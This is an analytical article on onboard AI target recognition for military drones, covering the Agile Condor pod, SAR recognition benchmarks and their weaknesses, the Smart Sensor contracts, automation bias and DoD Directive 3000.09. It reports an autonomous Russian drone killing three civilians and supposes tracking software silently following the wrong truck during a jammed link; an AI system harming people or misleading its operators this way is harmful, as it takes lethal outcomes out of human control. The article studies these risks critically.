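Recent research suggests that computing power is no longer the main obstacle to recognising targets on board. *Lightweight CNNs for Embedded SAR Ship Target Detection and Classification* (2025) reports real-time ship detection on a reprogrammable chip suitable for satellites, using radar data not yet fully processed into an image. *Online CS-based SAR Edge-Mapping* (2026) proposes a similar shortcut to save memory on cheap drones.

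Jacinto, Véstias and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate System for Onboard Target Recognition*, report nearly 100 percent accuracy on MSTAR in under 1.5 milliseconds and at 5.5 watts, on boards as cheap as a Raspberry Pi. Their network probably used finished images written out as a line of numbers, rather than the raw echoes they describe. Their longest samples have about 25,000 values, the size of a 158-by-158-pixel image, with the target as a peak in the middle, whereas in true raw data a vehicle's echoes would be spread over many pulses. In their harder test, at a 30-degree depression angle, they monitored training with the same images they used for the final score, which can inflate the result. The speed is still impressive, but the accuracy is weak evidence of how the network would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

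MSTAR itself is part of the problem. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. The ground around each type evidently differed enough to identify it. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a network that scored 99 percent while mostly ignoring the background, so not every network depends on these differences. The score alone does not show whether a network is relying on the vehicle or the background.

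A newer test set shows the difference. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a drone to take radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. They then tested ten classification methods, changing one condition at a time between training and testing. Random guessing would be right about 2.5 percent of the time.

| What changed after training | Best accuracy of any method |
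|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15 degrees to 30–60 | 43.1% |
| Terrain, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle | 29.0% |

These are the best scores in each row. The last three came from three different methods, so a drone with only one of them would do worse in at least one of those rows. For instance, the method that scored highest on new terrain scored 16.4 percent on vehicles seen from new sides. But telling 40 types of car, van and truck apart is harder than telling a tank from a truck, so a military system with a few broad classes might do better.

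On the same data, Shaya found that the background hurts performance when the terrain is new. His network scored 22.8 percent on whole images and 30.8 percent when he hid everything except a square around the vehicle. A larger model, already trained on about 180,000 radar images, did worse, scoring 16.8 percent on whole images.

Changes in depression angle are routine for a Reaper. At 26,000 feet, the altitude SRC advertises for the pod, the radar looks down at 15 degrees on a vehicle about 30 kilometres away and at 30 degrees on one 14 kilometres away, so flying towards a target can change the angle by 15 degrees. With the amount of training data held constant, Shaya's network averaged 57 percent accuracy when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest angle in its training data, 39 percent when the gap was 30 degrees and 26 percent when it was 45.

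Gaps in the training data for particular vehicles are more dangerous, because the software's output may not reveal them. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types from the test angle, but on images of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified only 9 percent of the test images of those ten and labelled nearly 90 percent as one of the 30. An operator would see the wrong vehicle's name, with nothing to show that the software lacked training images of the real vehicle from that angle.

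Armed forces are likely to have such gaps, since they cannot easily take radar images of an adversary's newest vehicles from every side. They can instead simulate the images from computer models of the vehicles. *Spiking Neural Approaches to SAR ATR* (Vineyard, Aimone and colleagues, 2022) reports that three standard networks scored 97 to 99 percent on MSTAR, but 81 to 89 percent when trained on simulated images and tested on real ones. A TrueNorth chip scored 83 percent on the simulated-to-real test. That test also used fewer training images and a different mix of vehicles, so simulation may not account for the whole drop.

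Shaya suggests a simple safeguard against unfamiliar viewing angles. The angle at which the aircraft took an image is always known, so the software can compare it with the closest angle in the training examples of each vehicle type and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. Terrain is harder to check because no single number measures how different a city street is from the fields in the training data.

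## Smart Sensor, the Reaper's future and the human decision

AFRL and SRC built the pod's computer, but other parts of the Pentagon were meant to supply some of its software. Project Maven used AI to analyse drone video and reduce human analysts' workload. According to Aviation Today, Google was the main contractor until 2018, when it withdrew after employees objected, and the data company Palantir took over. Smart Sensor, a JAIC project, aimed to run this kind of analysis on the drone itself.

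Colonel Boyd of the JAIC said in September 2020 that Smart Sensor was working with Maven and the Air Force on Agile Condor. The goal was "essentially autonomous tracking of whatever you want on the battlefield, theoretically". Inside Defense gave Maven's algorithms as an example of what the pod could run.

### Smart Sensor after 2020

In November 2020 the JAIC awarded General Atomics $93.3 million for Smart Sensor. In Defense Daily's *General Atomics Receives $93 Million To Work On JAIC's 'Smart Sensor'*, a JAIC spokesman gave the same reason for the project that AFRL had given for the pod, which was that processing data on board leaves less to transmit. But Smart Sensor had a wider scope, because AI would also control the aircraft's sensors and direct its flight, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Awarded Smart Sensor Contract* (2020).

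The Reaper was to carry the Lynx radar and a receiver that listens for radar and radio signals. Operators would use Metis, a General Atomics program in which they state what they want to achieve and receive automatic alerts. On a mission, the receiver might pick up an unfamiliar radar, and the software would point the Lynx towards it. If the Lynx image showed a vehicle, the aircraft would fly closer to look with its camera. Recognition errors do more harm in such a system than in one that only sends reports, because a false alarm can pull the aircraft away from a real target, and nobody would know what it missed in the meantime.

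In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over Smart Sensor. In 2023 General Atomics supported a 90-day deployment for US Indo-Pacific Command. The company said Smart Sensor was "successfully demonstrated" at sea during the deployment, but it gave no detection figures and did not say whether commanders used the results. Detecting targets is also easier on open water than in a city, because far fewer objects resemble a target.

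A second contract, worth $94.8 million, followed on 30 April 2024. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Awarded AI Smart Sensor Contract* (2024) describes a prototype that should work on any type of aircraft, conduct surveillance in contested areas and communicate with other platforms. The government agreed to pay the company's costs plus a fixed fee, as it often does when nobody can price the work reliably in advance. The two awards total $188 million, about seven times the $26.9 million in Agile Condor awards to SRC in 2021 and 2024.

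The second contract was due to end on 31 March 2026. Neither General Atomics nor the CDAO appears to have announced a next step, such as an extension, a final test or a decision to field the system. Responsibility for Smart Sensor's software may have moved again, because in July 2026 the U.S. Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gave a new manager authority over autonomy and AI for unmanned systems. The memo covers only the three smaller classes of drone, which exclude the Reaper, so the new office could oversee the software but not the aircraft that carried it.

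There is little evidence that Smart Sensor was Agile Condor's successor. The two projects shared an aircraft, a radar, a manufacturer and, for a time, the JAIC's staff. But General Atomics did not mention Agile Condor, AFRL or SRC when it announced either Smart Sensor contract, and AFRL kept paying SRC separately, with one award only a month before the second Smart Sensor contract. It is unknown whether Smart Sensor used any of the pod's hardware or software. If both projects did fly the JAIC's video algorithms, Smart Sensor would not have got them from the pod, because the JAIC already had them.

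### The pod and the Reaper in late 2026

SRC still offers Agile Condor but no longer centers its marketing on the pod. The company describes the system as "originally designed" for a pod and suggests other uses, such as processing video from 100 drones at once with several vehicle-mounted units.

There is no public record of the Air Force buying the pod in quantity or equipping a unit with it. The known contracts pay for development and demonstration. The flight demonstration that AFRL funded in 2024 was due by 8 October 2026, and no result has appeared. A classified purchase is possible, since Boyd said testing would continue in secret, but there is no public evidence of one.

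The Air Force is running short of Reapers. It had 182 at the end of fiscal 2025, counting the Air National Guard, and has since told Congress that about 135 remain, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*. General Atomics has closed the production line for that model. Defense One's *After heavy Reaper drone loses in Iran* (2026) reports that Iranian air defences destroyed dozens and that the losses have sped up the search for a replacement.

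The Reaper's replacement programme is called Massed Modular Aircraft. A Reaper can cost up to $50 million depending on what it carries (Wolfe, 2026), and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, calls reliance on aircraft costing more than $30 million "unsustainable". Defense One prices the new airframe at $10 million, excluding sensors and other systems. *Seven firms tapped for USAF uncrewed aircraft prototype design* (Singsit, 2026) reported on 7 December 2026 that the Air Force had chosen seven companies to take their designs towards prototypes.

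Onboard processing is more useful on a drone that the Air Force expects to lose, because the drone can send findings during the flight, before its recordings are lost with it. But an adversary could recover the recognition software from a crashed drone and study what it misses. AFRL foresaw part of this problem. Barnell and Raymond listed a secure processor among the pod's planned additions for fiscal 2018.

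### Newer processors

The new aircraft may not need a separate pod. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots that went on sale in 2025, measures about 10 by 9 centimetres and uses up to 130 watts. Nvidia advertises it at 2,070 teraflops, about 300 times the figure for the entire pod, mostly because the two figures are for different kinds of arithmetic.

The advertised figure counts operations on four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. It also assumes a neural network in which half the stored numbers are zero, so that the chip can skip them. Manufacturers often give low-precision speeds in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) to separate them from ordinary teraflops, which usually refer to 32-bit numbers. For 32-bit work, Thor has 2,560 small processors that can each do two operations per cycle at about 1.57 billion cycles per second:

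2,560 × 2 × 1.57 billion ≈ 8.0 trillion operations per second.

| Computer | Arithmetic | Peak speed (trillions of operations per second) | Power | Billions of operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile Condor, 2015 parts list | 32-bit (presumed) | 6.6 | 400–500 watts (goal) | 13–16 |
| Jetson Thor | 32-bit | 8.0 | 130 watts | 62 |
| Jetson Thor | 4-bit, half of stored numbers zero | 2,070 | 130 watts | about 16,000 |

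The row that applies depends on the task. To form a radar image, the computer must know the distance to each pixel to within a fraction of the radar's wavelength, which is about two centimetres for a radar like the Lynx. A number format with only 16 values would divide 25 kilometres into steps of more than a kilometre and a half, so radar imaging gains only about a factor of four in computing per watt. Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers much better, and the pod's 2012-era graphics chips had no fast mode for such numbers, so recognition could in principle gain a factor of about a thousand per watt.

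These are peak ratings, and the comparison favors Thor because its 130 watts exclude the power supplies, switches and data connections that the pod's power budget includes. Even so, one small module now roughly matches the 2015 pod at its harder job. A pod still makes sense for adding a computer to an aircraft already in service, because engineers can fit and replace it without opening the airframe, and it has its own cooling. SRC can also put newer boards in the old chassis. But the designers of a new drone can build the computer in from the start.

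### Detecting, nominating and attacking

Agile Condor's developers say it detects objects and nominates some of them to a person as possible targets. Attacking them is a separate step, using weapons the Reaper carries. The War Zone reported in 2020 that the Air Force insisted on keeping a person in the loop.

In its 2015 slides, AFRL foresaw operation with the "human out of the loop" for surveillance and survival, but the slides did not propose that the pod should fire weapons.

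Speed is a large part of the case for the pod. In the earlier example, one second of raw radar data took about ten minutes to send, and a truck travelling at 54 kilometres an hour would cover 9 kilometres in that time. A short list of candidates also lets analysts spend their time on the difficult ones. When an enemy jams the link, there may be no surveillance at all without onboard processing.

People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised fire, which wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it make the decision, because judging intent in close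 combat takes more than matching patterns.

His story also shows why a person in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Ramos was that person, and all the evidence he had supported the wrong conclusion. A machine's nomination is one more piece of evidence, and if the operator checks it against the same radar image the software used, the check is hardly independent.

### Accepting the machine's nominations

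Critics worry that operators will approve nominations out of habit, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

In the invented district from the discussion of flight tests, the software sent 9 correct reports and about 100 false ones. If the operators accept all the correct reports and 5 percent of the false ones, they end up with about 14 supposed targets, 5 of them wrong. If tiredness or trust in the software raises that 5 percent to 20, they accept about 20 wrong targets, more than twice the number of real ones. Better software would send fewer false reports, but it might also make each one more dangerous, because an operator who has seen 200 correct reports in a row has little reason to look hard at the next.

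Defenders of the pod can reasonably reply that a Patriot crew had seconds to decide, whereas a Reaper can often circle for hours while its crew takes a closer look. They can also argue that the pod should be compared with tired analysts watching raw video, who also misidentify things. Designers can help by, for example, showing the area around the object as well as the cut-out, or asking operators for their own judgement before revealing the software's. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images to check that screeners are paying attention, and the Air Force could do the same with false nominations. All of this can be tested, but neither AFRL nor the companies appear to have published a trial that measured how operators respond to the pod's reports.

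### When the link is down

Most of those replies assume that the operator can ask for another look. Nobody can do that when the link is jammed, so people are least able to check the pod when it is most useful.

This matters even if humans make every decision about force, because the surveillance software could still cause a mistaken attack. Suppose an operator has correctly identified a truck as a target when the link fails. The pod keeps tracking it, as Boyd described, but when the truck passes a similar one at a junction, the software starts following the wrong vehicle. When the link returns, the crew sees the second truck under the same track label and may attack it based on the operator's identification of the first.

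The crew could guard against this by identifying the truck again or by reviewing what happened during the gap. An hour of compressed video would take about 47 minutes to send over the channel in the earlier example, so it would be better for the pod to send only the moments when the tracked vehicle came close to another or went out of sight.

Some drones already attack without a link to their operators. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Ukraine in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. It steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The operators had chosen a category of target, and General Atomics' "pre-defined targets of interest" are also categories.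 Agile Condor would have sent a report instead of attacking. That very large difference lies more in what the aircraft is connected to and allowed to do than in the recognition software.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law handles such cases badly, because criminal responsibility requires intent tied to a particular attack, and once a drone is jammed, the only human input is the instructions people gave before launch. Others hold that existing law is enough, since whoever deploys a weapon stays responsible for the precautions taken. This second view is less convincing if the drone acts without waiting for its crew.

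### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find, track and prioritise candidates by itself. A Reaper using Agile Condor as the pod's makers describe would be semi-autonomous, a category in which Human Rights Watch (2023) also places remotely operated armed drones.

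The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person to approve every shot. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. Outsiders cannot see how the Pentagon applies the directive, since officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

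The original 2012 version prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft from selecting and engaging new targets by itself if communications failed. That rule would stop a Reaper from attacking something the pod had found while the link was down. It would not prevent a strike on the misidentified truck, because in that case the crew gives the order.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any revision that would shorten testing or limit the human judgement of commanders and operators. The deadline passed in early September, but no public report has surfaced that the Pentagon has issued the new version. The January 2023 text therefore appears to be the latest published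 version.

For a system like Agile Condor, the definitions may matter most. Under the 2023 definitions, a computer that only monitors and reports is not a weapon, so a weapons review can leave out its error rates even when a crew relies on its reports to decide where to fire. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require reviewers to examine the software that nominates targets along with the weapon that hits them.
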